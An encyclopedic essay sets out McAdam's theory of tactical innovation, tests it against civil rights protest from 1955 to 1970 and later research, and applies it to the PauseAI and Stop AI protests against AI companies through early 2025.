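# McAdam's theory of tactical innovation and adaptation, applied to AI protest movements

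## McAdam's 1983 theory and the civil rights movement, 1955 to 1970

Tactical innovation theory is a sociological account of why protest comes in bursts. A movement may mount hundreds of actions in one spring and very few in the next, even though its grievance has hardly changed. In *Tactical Innovation and the Pace of Insurgency*, the American sociologist Doug McAdam (1983) proposed that protest surges when a movement finds a method its opponents are not ready for, and falls off once they learn to deal with it. He developed the idea by studying Black protest in the United States between 1955 and 1970.

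In this research, a challenger is a group without routine access to the decisions that affect it, a definition that McAdam (1999), in *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*, took from the sociologist William Gamson. A challenger has little to trade, so it needs leverage, which is the ability to make an opponent bargain by harming the opponent's interests or withholding something the opponent needs. McAdam used the term tactical innovation for a protest technique that opponents have not prepared for. Such a technique creates leverage because police, officials and shopkeepers do not yet know how to respond to it.

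The advantage lasts only until opponents, trying one response after another, find one that neutralises the technique, a step McAdam called tactical adaptation. The old imbalance of power then returns, protesters gain less for the same risk, and activity drops until somebody invents a new technique. McAdam called this repeated exchange tactical interaction and compared it to chess. He wanted the interaction to explain the pace of insurgency, meaning how many protest actions a movement carries out in a given period.

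Taylor and Van Dyke (2004), in *Get up, Stand up*, a survey of research on protest tactics, attribute the success of the early 1960s innovations to their capacity for disruption and to the further protest they set off, as people elsewhere saw that a method worked and copied it. The survey also describes how tactics lose their effect, as a demonstration that frightened the authorities the first time becomes a ritual after many repetitions. This account assumes that activists judge tactics by results, but Doherty and Hayes (2018), in *Tactics and Strategic Action*, object that the chess analogy leaves out identity and moral taste. People also choose ways of protesting that express who they are, and a group attached to its method may keep using it long after opponents have learned to counter it.

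A clever tactic also achieves little unless the political system is vulnerable to challenge and the movement is strongly organised. McAdam's 1983 theory takes both conditions as given. They come from the political process model, which he had set out in his 1982 book *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency, 1930-1970*. In this model, a movement depends on political opportunity (conditions outside the movement that make the system more open to its challenge), on organisations through which people can act, and on "cognitive liberation", a shared belief that their situation is unjust and that they can change it together.

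In the civil rights case, the opportunity grew partly out of the collapse of cotton farming. Large numbers of Black southerners moved north, from states that kept them from voting to seven industrial states that candidates needed to win the presidency. McAdam calculated that the Republican Thomas Dewey would have won in 1944 or 1948 if Black voters had reversed their preferences. In 1999 McAdam gave more weight to the Cold War. Harry Truman was weaker electorally than Franklin Roosevelt and had more to lose by angering the white South, yet he acted on civil rights where Roosevelt had kept silent. McAdam argues that Truman did so because American racism had become a liability abroad.

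Organisation grew in the same decades, as Black southerners moved to southern cities, where churches and colleges gained members and money. The sociologist Pamela Oliver summarises the 1982 book in *Reading and Lecture notes for social movements classes*. According to her notes, churches, colleges and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) accounted for 74 per cent of protest events between 1955 and 1960, including events that followed from ones they had started. Thirty of the 35 NAACP leaders in the data had occupations that white employers did not control, so those employers could not stop them by sacking them.

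The book uses political opportunity and organisation to explain how a Black protest movement became possible in the 1950s. Because both change slowly, they cannot easily explain why activity jumped in one season and sank in another. The article explains those changes by tactics. McAdam later came to think his account of opportunity was too narrow, and argued in 1999 that in democracies a perceived threat to a group's interests can also set off protest.

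### The evidence from The New York Times Index

McAdam drew his data from The New York Times Index, which carries a short synopsis of each story in the newspaper. He sorted every relevant synopsis from 1955 to 1970 into categories, counted them, and compared the peaks and troughs with when new protest techniques appeared. He reported a "strong correspondence" between new techniques and peaks in activity, and attributed the lulls to opponents finding effective counters.

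Taylor and Van Dyke point out that counts of this kind favour public events such as marches and strikes and greatly underestimate the total, because they miss protest inside institutions and anything else that reporters do not see. The problem is worse for this theory because editors like novelty. The first sit-in is national news, but the fortieth in the same state may get no story, so part of any peak could reflect the newspaper's level of interest. The match in timing also does not show which caused which, because a movement that is already busy has more people trying new tactics. Later statistical studies of civil rights protest used longer runs of data, but the 1983 evidence alone shows only a pattern in time.

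### Boycotts, sit-ins and freedom rides

The sequence begins with the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, where Black residents stopped riding the city's segregated buses in December 1955 and stayed off for more than a year. The bus company depended on their fares and lost money. Morris (1999) argues in *A Retrospective on the Civil Rights Movement* that nonviolence mattered as much as the lost money, because white officials could not use open violence to crush the boycott without serious repercussions.

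Prosecutors in Montgomery indicted Martin Luther King Jr. and dozens of others under an anti-boycott law, and the city sought an injunction against the car pools that carried people to work. White supremacists bombed the homes of boycott leaders, and many more joined the Citizens' Councils, which were formed to defend segregation. According to Oliver, the councils' membership rose from 60,000 in November 1955 to 250,000 in the three months following Montgomery. Protest then declined for the rest of the decade. In *Local Protest and Federal Policy* (2015), Andrews and Gaby associate these years with white "massive resistance".

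This fits the theory, but the Montgomery boycott ended in victory after the Supreme Court struck down bus segregation in Alabama. A count of events doesn't show whether a lull followed a defeat or a victory, and the late 1950s had some of both. A boycott also works only against a business that needs the boycotters' custom.

Sit-ins removed that limit. A boycott needed most of a community to take part before it had an effect, but a handful of students with a few free hours could stop a lunch counter from trading, and the prospect of trouble kept other shoppers away. On February 1, 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked for service. Within a month, Morris writes, the sit-ins had become a mass movement across the South. They spread so quickly in large part because students at Black colleges lived together and could organise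 overnight. Protesters soon adapted the tactic to other places, holding "wade-ins" at segregated pools and "kneel-ins" at segregated churches.

Store managers closed their counters, white crowds attacked the students, and police arrested them for trespass or disorder. Arrests were effective because the movement could not afford bail. At a strategy conference held by the new Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) in October 1960, some activists proposed "Jail-No-Bail". Protesters would serve their sentences to save money and, they hoped, dramatise the injustice, according to the Civil Rights Movement Archive, a website kept by veterans of the movement. Opponents had adapted to the sit-ins, and protesters were adapting in turn, but the main wave of sit-ins had already passed that spring.

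In May 1961 the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) sent Black and white volunteers together through the South on interstate buses. These freedom rides put pressure mainly on the federal government. The Supreme Court had already outlawed segregation in interstate bus stations, so the mobs that beat riders in Alabama were defying federal law while foreign reporters watched. President John F. Kennedy's administration sent marshals. According to Oliver, white violence in the early 1960s generally followed movement actions by about a month, and the violence forced a reluctant federal government to act.

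Mississippi officials prevented the kind of violence that had led Washington to intervene in the Freedom Rides. Police kept mobs away from the bus station in Jackson and arrested the riders as they arrived, and the courts sent many of them to the state penitentiary. Without riots in the news, the federal government had no emergency to deal with. Federal regulators then ordered interstate terminals to desegregate, which removed the reason for the rides, and the Kennedys tried to steer activists from confrontation towards voter registration. Andrews and Gaby quote Roy Wilkins, who led the NAACP, describing 1962 as "perhaps the lowest moment" of the Kennedy years for the movement.

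### Albany and Birmingham

In the next technique, the community-wide campaign, organisers attacked segregation across a whole town at once with marches, sit-ins, boycotts and lawsuits, and with enough volunteers to fill the jails. They aimed to create general disorder that would leave police without cells and shops without customers, and put higher authorities under pressure to end the crisis.

Albany, in southwest Georgia, was an early trial. SNCC began demonstrations there in the autumn of 1961, and by December the police had jailed more than five hundred people, according to BlackPast's *Albany Movement (1961-1962)*. The police chief, Laurie Pritchett, had thought about what such a campaign needs and tried to withhold it. He ordered his officers to avoid brutality, at least when television cameras and reporters were present, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Albany Movement*.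 SaportaReport, an Atlanta news site, reports that he had marchers charged with disturbing the peace or disorderly conduct because charges under the segregation ordinances would have invited federal intervention. It also reports that he moved prisoners to cells in outlying counties when the city jail filled up.

Albany's white leaders also made sure that King did not stay in jail. In December he accepted bail because he believed the city had agreed to concessions, then learned that it would consider none of the movement's demands. The following summer he chose jail over a fine, but a white attorney paid the fine anonymously and the jailers released King against his will. Julian Bond, who had worked for SNCC, said in a lecture (FromThePage's *Speech concerning Civil Rights Movement overview, no date*) that King's arrival drew national attention "but no federal response", and that the demonstrations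 ended after a year with little change. Pritchett showed restraint where reporters were looking, but Bond also recalled burnings and beatings in the rural counties around Albany, where SNCC was trying to register voters.

King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), used the same technique in Birmingham, Alabama, in the spring of 1963. Black people called the city "Bombingham" for its history of racist attacks. King and the Birmingham minister Fred Shuttlesworth met in February to plan Project C, for "confrontation". According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the planners wanted to force the Kennedy administration to intervene, and they first timed the campaign's economic boycott for the Easter shopping season.

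On May 2 more than a thousand Black students tried to march downtown, and police arrested hundreds. When hundreds more gathered the next day, the commissioner of public safety, Eugene "Bull" Connor, ordered police and firefighters to use force. According to an account that the Mesa Arts Center reproduces for schools, pictures of children being sprayed with fire hoses and attacked by police dogs spread around the world. By May 7 business in the downtown stores had stopped, and that night a committee of the city's white elite agreed to negotiate, according to History Hit's *Birmingham and Project C*.

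The pace of protest then rose, as the theory predicts. Morris cites a count of 758 demonstrations in 186 cities in the ten weeks after Birmingham, with at least 14,733 arrests. The Civil Rights Movement Archive counted ten murders and at least 35 bombings by white supremacists in response to the year's protests, but the violence failed to stop them. On June 11 Kennedy asked Congress for a law against segregation in restaurants, hotels and shops, which became the Civil Rights Act in July 1964.

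The contrast between Albany and Birmingham best illustrates McAdam's argument, because the technique was much the same, SCLC was involved in both places, and the campaigns were less than two years apart. The most visible difference was the police response. The contrast also complicates the theory. The community-wide campaign worked in Birmingham, and again in Selma, Alabama, in 1965, where police violence against a voting rights campaign helped bring about the Voting Rights Act. A simple reading of the theory would have predicted failure, because Pritchett had already worked out an effective counter in Albany, the technique's first large trial. An adaptation evidently helps only the opponents who have learned it. Connor could have copied Pritchett and did not, and a challenger who is free to choose where to campaign can look for an opponent who has not learned the counter or cannot restrain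 himself.

It is unclear how much of the difference between the two cities policing explains. Morris blames Albany's failure on conflict between SCLC and SNCC, which would make it a failure of organisation, one of McAdam's preconditions. Both explanations could hold, since a divided movement is easier to wait out, but comparing only two cities cannot show how much each contributed. The struggle in southwest Georgia did, however, continue for decades after King left, much of it out of national view (Wall, 2018, *Settling Down for the Long Haul*).

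Andrews and Gaby accept that the dogs and hoses in Birmingham mattered, but argue that the spread of protest influenced the administration more. The Justice Department had first tried to calm individual towns and persuade national companies to desegregate voluntarily. As its officials came to see the protests as widespread, lasting and disruptive, they concluded that local settlements would not hold. On this account, hundreds of lesser-known demonstrations, most of them aimed at local businesses, were decisive. This is consistent with McAdam's mechanism, but it gives more importance to the number of people who took up a new tactic than to the shock the tactic caused.

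### Riots and the decline after 1965

The last technique in the sequence is the urban riot, from Harlem in 1964 and Watts, in Los Angeles, in 1965 to the outbreaks that followed King's murder in 1968. It is debatable whether a riot is a tactic. Taylor and Van Dyke accept that people in seemingly spontaneous uprisings may be acting strategically, but nobody planned Watts the way King and Shuttlesworth planned Birmingham. The harm was large and immediate, as property burned and the authorities lost control of the streets.

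Police and National Guard troops put the riots down by force, and the politics of "law and order" made force popular. In the South in 1963, officials' violence had discredited them and brought the federal government in on the movement's side. After the riots, by contrast, white leaders treated rioting as crime, and the federal government became openly hostile to Black protest. The riots also involved different opponents from the southern segregationists in McAdam's argument. Most of the large riots took place in northern and western cities, against police forces and city governments that had played little part in the earlier exchanges.

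Protest declined towards 1970, and opponents' success in containing the riots is only one possible cause. The political value of the Black vote fell, because Democrats could count on it and Republicans had stopped competing for it. Oliver lists further causes from the 1982 book: the Vietnam War drew white attention away, internal disputes grew, and CORE and SNCC collapsed when outside donors withdrew their money. With both political opportunity and organisation declining, the movement would probably have slowed down whatever tactics it invented. The end of the period is therefore much weaker evidence for the tactical argument than the rise and fall of protest between 1960 and 1963.

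## How later research tested and revised the theory

McAdam found that bursts of protest coincided with new techniques. This timing doesn't show whether a new technique set off a burst, came out of one already under way, or shared a cause with it, such as the growth of Black colleges. To find out, researchers need to compare cities or years that differ in tactics but are otherwise alike, which they can't do with a single national count.

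Later research also measured how much the newspaper count leaves out. Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, found that The New York Times missed 32 of the 66 southern cities where sit-ins began in the ten weeks after Greensboro. Their earlier paper, *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion* (2006), found that large newspapers from Atlanta, Charlotte, Houston and Miami were most likely to mention a city's campaign in the week after its first sit-in. Suppose a newspaper reports half of all protests while a tactic is new and a quarter once it is familiar. If activists keep holding 40 protests a month, the monthly count will fall from 20 to 10. This bias cannot have created the surge of 1960, which also appears in lists compiled at the time from many newspapers, but it may have made the later decline look steeper than it was.

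### Political conditions and the pace of protest

In *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003) extended McAdam's annual counts to 50 years by coding the same newspaper index for the years before and after his. They counted only nonviolent protest and left out riots, meetings and press releases. They published the counts as logarithms, which convert back to the following totals for the main civil rights years.

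| Year | Protests | Event in McAdam's sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 7 | Montgomery boycott begins in December |
| 1956 | 51 | Montgomery boycott continues |
| 1957 | 27 | |
| 1958 | 16 | |
| 1959 | 11 | |
| 1960 | 162 | Sit-ins |
| 1961 | 93 | Freedom rides |
| 1962 | 76 | |
| 1963 | 133 | Birmingham |
| 1964 | 44 | |
| 1965 | 240 | Selma |
| 1966 | 61 | |

The peaks of 1956, 1960 and 1963 fit the theory well. The highest peak, in 1965, fits less well, because the Selma campaign used much the same technique as the Birmingham campaign two years earlier. Despite the freedom rides, the total for 1961 was no higher than for 1960, though annual figures can hide a burst that lasted a few weeks.

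Jenkins and colleagues used regression to estimate how the number of protests changed with each condition while the others stayed fixed. In their main model, a year in which different parties controlled the presidency and parts of Congress had about 2.3 times as many protests as an otherwise similar year. Protest also rose with the number of northern Democrats in Congress when a Democrat was president. A 10 per cent larger NAACP membership was associated with about 17 per cent more protest, although this result weakened in some versions of the model. Grievances mattered too. Protest rose when Black incomes fell further behind white incomes, and it rose with American deaths in Vietnam until those deaths reached a high level.

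These results support the two preconditions that McAdam took from his earlier book, political opportunity and organisation. They do not rule out a substantial role for tactics, even though the model accounts for about 91 per cent of the variation in the logged counts. One of the model's most powerful variables marks years before 1968 in which a sitting Republican president or vice-president ran for the White House. Jenkins and colleagues reasoned that Cold War pressure made such candidates more open to civil rights demands. The variable applies only to 1956 and 1960, which were also the years of the Montgomery boycott and the sit-ins. The estimated effect of these campaigns is a roughly twelvefold increase in protest, but two cases are too few to tell whether the candidates or the tactics were responsible.

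The regression has no variable for tactics, so it does not directly test McAdam's central claim. Andrews and Biggs reran the analysis and found that long-term social and political changes predicted slightly more protest in the late 1950s than in the early 1950s, but an increase far smaller than the jump in 1960. Something that changed faster must also have contributed, and a new tactic is one possibility.

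The study also suggests a different reason for protest to decline. Each additional Black member of Congress was associated with about 11 per cent fewer protests, probably because people who can lobby have less need to march. McAdam attributed lulls to opponents learning to neutralise a technique, but a movement can also slow down because it has won political access. Jenkins and colleagues had no measure of police behaviour, so they could not compare the two explanations. They also did not find that Republican re-election campaigns after 1968, which they treated as a threat to Black Americans, produced more protest. That result does not support McAdam's later argument about threat, although the campaigns are a narrow measure of threat.

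### How the sit-ins spread

Activists had used sit-ins well before 1960. CORE activists occupied a Chicago restaurant in 1943, and NAACP youth groups led sit-ins in Wichita, Kansas, and Oklahoma City in 1958. The Oklahoma City protests forced several lunch counters to serve Black customers, but they did not set off a wave of sit-ins across the South, and the four students in Greensboro said they had not heard of them. A technique can therefore catch opponents unprepared, and even succeed, without increasing the pace of protest nationally.

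To find out why some southern cities had sit-ins in 1960 and others didn't, Andrews and Biggs compared 334 of them, including the 268 where no sit-in took place. For each day from February 1 to April 14, they estimated the chance that a city that had not yet had a sit-in would have its first. They then tested whether the tactic had spread through movement organisations, personal networks or the news.

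Andrews and Biggs concluded that a small group of committed activists mattered more than a large membership. A CORE chapter almost tripled a typical city's daily chance of a first sit-in, and an NAACP college chapter more than doubled it, while ordinary NAACP membership made no detectable difference. The number of Black college students had the largest effect. Raising it from 16, the figure for the median city, to 425 increased the chance almost ninefold.

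News reports carried the tactic from city to city. When a sit-in began in one city, the chance of a first sit-in tripled over the next three days in cities where its newspaper circulated, even 250 miles away. The researchers found no sign that sit-ins spread through personal ties between colleges, although they could measure those ties only through sports leagues. Protesters' recollections agree with the statistics. Lonnie King, a student in Atlanta, read about the Greensboro sit-in in a Black newspaper and showed the article to Julian Bond, and the two later led Atlanta's sit-ins.

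This supports McAdam's claim that a new tactic can set off a wave of protest, but gives a different reason. Potential protesters took heart from the number of other people joining in. "The damned thing is spreading all over the place," a student leader in Raleigh, North Carolina, complained on February 9, and sit-ins began there the next day. Taylor and Van Dyke had suggested that people copied the sit-ins because they saw that the method worked, but by mid-April the tactic had reached 66 cities and almost none had given way.

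The evidence on how the wave ended is thinner. Andrews and Biggs could not collect reliable daily figures on arrests and violence, but they judged from historical accounts that repression had little effect on the spread of sit-ins to new cities. Most arrests came late and in a few places. The wave may have slowed because it had already reached many of the cities with large student populations and less severe repression. If news reports spread the tactic, a loss of interest among editors could also have slowed it, even without repression. The study stopped following each city after its first sit-in, so it does not rule out adaptation within cities that already had sit-ins.

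### Which cities desegregated

Biggs and Andrews studied whether the sit-ins had led to desegregation in the same 334 cities. By the end of 1961, at least some lunch counters in 90 of the cities had begun serving Black customers. They controlled for conditions that might have affected both protest and desegregation, including the number of students, the strength of civil rights organisations, Black incomes and support for segregationist politicians. After these controls, a sit-in in the spring of 1960 multiplied a city's odds of desegregating (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it did not) by about five. With a separate list of desegregated cities, the figure was about seven.

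These figures are good evidence for the link between disruption and leverage. They are weaker evidence about novelty, because the study compares cities with and without sit-ins and doesn't compare new tactics with familiar ones. An unmeasured difference between the cities could also explain part of the result. When the researchers removed one measure of Black employment from the model, the estimate for 1960 fell from 5 to 2.8 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

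Seventy-eight cities had desegregated lunch counters by December 8, 1960, but only 12 more did so over the next year. McAdam's theory would predict this slowdown if store owners and officials had learned to withstand the sit-ins. But the cities most ready to give way may simply have done so first, leaving those with the most determined segregationists. White segregationist organisations cut a city's odds of desegregating by 1960 to about a sixth of what they would otherwise have been.

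Opponents also learned from one another, which helped the movement. In Austin, Texas, the managers of two national chain stores refused to desegregate unless local stores joined them, because they feared customers would single them out. Once stores in one city had desegregated, stores in nearby cities became more likely to follow, even where there had been no sit-in. Some owners may have wanted to avoid protests, and others may have seen that stores in neighbouring cities had lost little trade. McAdam describes opponents who adapt by neutralising a tactic, but they can also adapt by conceding early.

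Together, the two studies suggest that starting protests and winning concessions require different organisations. NAACP membership had no visible effect on where sit-ins began, but it increased the odds that a city would desegregate. Established leaders had the contacts to negotiate once students had created pressure.

Biggs and Andrews caution against generalizing too far from their findings. The sit-ins targeted downtown stores that depended partly on Black customers, and white shoppers stayed away to avoid the trouble. The protests were also part of a wave that spread quickly across a whole region. Biggs and Andrews expect disruption to achieve less when few people see it, when the target does not need the protesters' business, or when a campaign is not part of a wider wave.

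### Where new tactics come from

McAdam's account implies that defeat encourages movements to invent new tactics, because they must replace those that have stopped working. Wang's *Tactical Innovation in Protest* (2013) instead examined the kinds of protest where new tactics appeared, using data on more than 23,000 US events from 1960 to 1995. He later published the research with the sociologist Sarah Soule as *Tactical innovation in social movements* (2016).

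The research distinguishes between introducing a new tactic and combining existing ones in a new way, such as a march that ends in a sit-in. New combinations were more common at protests that brought together demands from different movements, presumably because participants knew different methods and could borrow from each other. Entirely new tactics were more common at protests by marginal movements, whose demands had few connections to those of other movements.

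These findings add sources of innovation that McAdam's chess analogy leaves out. A group may invent a tactic because of whom it works with or how isolated it is, regardless of what its opponents have just done. The findings do not show that defeat is unimportant or that the new tactics worked, since a tactic that is new to a set of records may still be easy for the police to handle.

Doherty and Hayes question a different part of the chess analogy, the idea that protesters move and authorities then respond. They argue that both sides shape a tactic together, sometimes before anyone has used it. Activists had planned mass civil disobedience at the site of the Paris climate conference in December 2015, but the state of emergency that the French government declared after terrorist attacks the month before made this practically impossible. They prepared instead to defy a ban on gatherings by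 demonstrating near the Arc de Triomphe. The authorities gave permission at the last minute, so the roughly 5,000 people who came were no longer breaking the law.

In McAdam's terms, the government adapted twice before the protest began, first by banning it and then by allowing it. The activists still called it disobedience because disobedience was part of how they saw themselves. A count of events would show only one legal demonstration, not the exchange that produced it.

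A change of strategy can also look like a lull in event counts. Doherty and Hayes describe Swedish activists who reconsidered their methods after riots at a European summit in Gothenburg in 2001. After long discussion, they moved from confrontational mass protest to small local projects, which would hardly appear in a newspaper index. The change supports McAdam's view that activists learn from experience.

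### Violence, news coverage and votes

McAdam treated urban riots as the last tactical innovation of the period. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow asked how such violence affected people who were neither protesters nor their direct opponents. He argued that disruption attracts reporters, but that protesters' conduct strongly influences whether they write about rights or disorder. Police violence against peaceful protesters brings more coverage and keeps attention on the protesters' demands. When protesters are violent, coverage shifts to disorder, even if the police are violent too.

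Public opinion shifted along with these changes. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963, around the time of the Birmingham campaign. By August 1967, after several summers of riots, about 41 per cent named crime, riots and related issues.

Wasow then compared votes in counties within 100 miles of a protest with votes in similar counties farther away. He used the Democratic share of the presidential vote as a rough measure of support for Black interests. Nonviolent protest raised that share by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, while violent protest lowered it by about 2.2 to 5.4 points in counties that were at least 90 per cent white.

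Riots might have broken out in places where voters were already turning away from the Democrats, so Wasow also used rainfall in the week after King's murder to estimate the riots' effect. Rain keeps people off the streets, but a wet week in April should not otherwise affect a vote in November. He found that the riots lost the Democrats 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain earlier or later that month, when few riots took place, had no such relationship with the vote. This method deals with the problem of timing far better than McAdam's counts could, but the size of the effect remains uncertain because simpler comparisons of the same riots gave a loss of less than two points.

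Wasow also simulated the 1968 presidential election without the 137 violent protests that followed Martin Luther King Jr.'s murder. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75 per cent of the simulations. Wasow assumed that all the votes Humphrey regained would have come from Nixon, although the segregationist George Wallace was also running.

If Wasow is right, a tactic can catch the authorities unprepared and still weaken the movement by winning the authorities new supporters, even if they never devise a clever counter. His account also bears on the comparison between Albany and Birmingham. In July 1962 some people in Albany threw bricks and bottles at the police, The New York Times put the story on its front page, and King called off further protests for a "day of penance". Laurie Pritchett's restraint had denied the movement pictures of police brutality, and the bottle-throwing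 then gave reporters a story about disorder.

Votes are only one measure of success. Wasow cites research that found increased welfare spending after riots under certain conditions, and a study that found greater support for some education measures after rioting in Los Angeles. The political scientist Ryan Enos, who worked on the Los Angeles study, cautioned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying Wasow's results directly to later unrest, because racial tension was near its peak in the 1960s and the riots were far more destructive. Wasow's main data on violence cover only events with at least 30 participants and detectable injury or damage, so they provide little evidence about small acts of sabotage. His comparison also does not separate legal marches from peaceful lawbreaking such as sit-ins.

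## AI protest from open letters to blockades and hunger strikes, 2023 to October 2025

Organised protest against advanced AI began in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The protesters feared that companies would build systems nobody could control, and many believed this could lead to human extinction. No published study appears to have applied McAdam's 1983 article to their movement, so applying it here requires some interpretation.

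Two small groups most clearly fit the definition of a challenger. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants all developers to pause together on building more capable frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). Stop AI, founded in 2024 and based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI smarter than humans. Their main opponents are OpenAI and its rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with the police, prosecutors and judges who deal with protests at the companies' offices. Governments are harder to place because they employ the police, but only they could impose a pause on every company. Protesters therefore also try to win them over, as civil rights activists did with the Kennedy administration.

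The protesters' leverage is less clear. Downtown stores in the South needed Black customers, but AI companies do not need a few dozen activists as customers. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* points instead to the supply of chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop. But the protesters do not control these companies and can only lobby them or the governments that have power over them.

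Employees have leverage over a company because it needs their work. According to *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an analysis published in Waging Nonviolence by a member of the research group Social Change Lab, Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme using AI in warfare, after its workers walked out. Protesters outside a company can instead threaten its reputation, appeal to its staff or block its entrance, and the groups tried all three.

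### Political opportunity and organisation

McAdam's first condition, political opportunity, was partly met. Governments became more willing to regulate AI in 2023 and early 2024. President Joe Biden directed developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. By late 2025 this opportunity had shrunk. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's order, the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its act, and a network of political funds backed by technology investors had raised more than $100 million to support pro-AI candidates. Even when conditions were most favourable, governments were considering tests and reporting rules, which fall well short of a pause.

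The movement was much weaker on McAdam's second condition, organisation. About 60 volunteers attended PauseAI's first conference, in London in June 2025, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Stop AI consisted mostly of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. The sit-ins showed that a protest can succeed even if it starts small, but the activists who started them could recruit from whole campuses. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said in 2024 that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

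Polls suggested that the movement had many sympathisers. In a 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 63 per cent of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. But in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organiser of Stop AI noted that answering a poll takes little commitment and expected that most Americans did not "feel strongly yet". If so, the movement also lacked what McAdam called cognitive liberation.

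### The open letter and the first demonstrations

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not pause quickly. The letter's page, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (FLI, 2023), lists 31,810 signatures.

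The letter made headlines around the world but did the companies almost no harm. A year later Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote on behalf of FLI that they had not paused and "if anything they have sped up". He listed the new government measures as progress, but the letter was at most one cause of them. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. The demand was new, but companies and governments were long used to handling open letters. Many signatories were also poor examples of challengers, since they included industry executives and leading researchers who could already reach decision-makers.

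The letter did inspire people without such access. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May. On May 23 the group protested at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, counted five members, one with a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". According to PauseAI (2023), they wanted governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit on AI risk and pause development. The protest did not interrupt Microsoft's event, and small protests with placards were nothing new to a company that size. Britain held a summit that November, though probably not because of the Brussels protest, and PauseAI protested outside it.

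PauseAI lists eleven protests in the twelve weeks from May 19, 2023, including one it did not officially organise, but only four in the following six months. On McAdam's account, a fall like this should follow an effective counter by opponents, but these protests gave opponents little to counter because they were lawful and did not obstruct anyone. The initial excitement after the letter may have worn off. The numbers are also too small to support a firm conclusion, especially as the list counts an international day of protest in October as one event. Gordon (2024) reported in *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* that protests took place in thirteen countries in May 2024, before a second AI summit in Seoul.

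### Why PauseAI and Stop AI chose different tactics

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI's rules forbid. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

PauseAI expects protest to work by attracting attention and recruits, and believes "even small protests can get very good media coverage" because the subject is new. It also asks volunteers to act as amateur lobbyists, and a politician may be less willing to meet a group known for getting arrested. PauseAI US checks protesters' signs for anything that might suggest violence and assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. "Our mission is to deliver a moral message, never a threat," it said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

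Stop AI's founders thought there was too little time for this. In its proposal, Stop AI concedes that peaceful civil disobedience may fail but argues that "it is worth trying if we are all going to die". The group borrowed its method from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads and company entrances, and which Stop AI credited with ending new oil and gas licences in Britain. Stop AI also cited research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth to argue that a movement can win once 3.5 per cent of the population actively takes part. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. The research covered campaigns to overthrow governments, so it offers little evidence on whether protesters can get a technology banned.

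Reichstadter's history also mattered. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in Miami and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, according to Morgan (2026). This supports Doherty and Hayes's point that people choose tactics partly to express who they are. It also shows that a movement can gain a tactic from someone who used it elsewhere, without a defeat prompting the change.

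### Blocking OpenAI's doors

In the autumn of 2024, Stop AI began direct action, meaning protest that obstructs the activity it opposes. According to Stop AI, the authorities charged Kirchner and Reichstadter with blocking the road outside one OpenAI office in San Francisco on September 12 and the entrance to another on September 24 and October 21. The group wanted governments to shut down the development of general-purpose AI and destroy existing models at or above GPT-4's level.

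The organiser's post sets out the plan for October 21. Protesters would sit in front of the gate until police arrested them, return after their release, and repeat this until a judge held them in custody. At trial they would use the necessity defence, the argument that breaking a law was justified because it prevented a greater harm. The organiser hoped an acquittal would leave them free to keep blocking AI offices. The plan included arrest, as did the "Jail-No-Bail" proposal of 1960.

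Stop AI claims in its proposal that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. The organiser hoped only to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention, which is more plausible. Students at a lunch counter occupied seats the store needed for paying customers, but OpenAI's models run in data centres, and its staff can work on them from elsewhere. The defendants later agreed that they had prevented business operations, but there is no sign that they slowed OpenAI's research.

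On Saturday, February 22, 2025, Stop AI protested at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street. It demanded that the government close OpenAI and ban AGI, and that the FBI investigate the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide, a finding his parents disputed. About 35 people came, according to Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*. Reichstadter chained and locked the front doors, and several protesters sat down in front of them.

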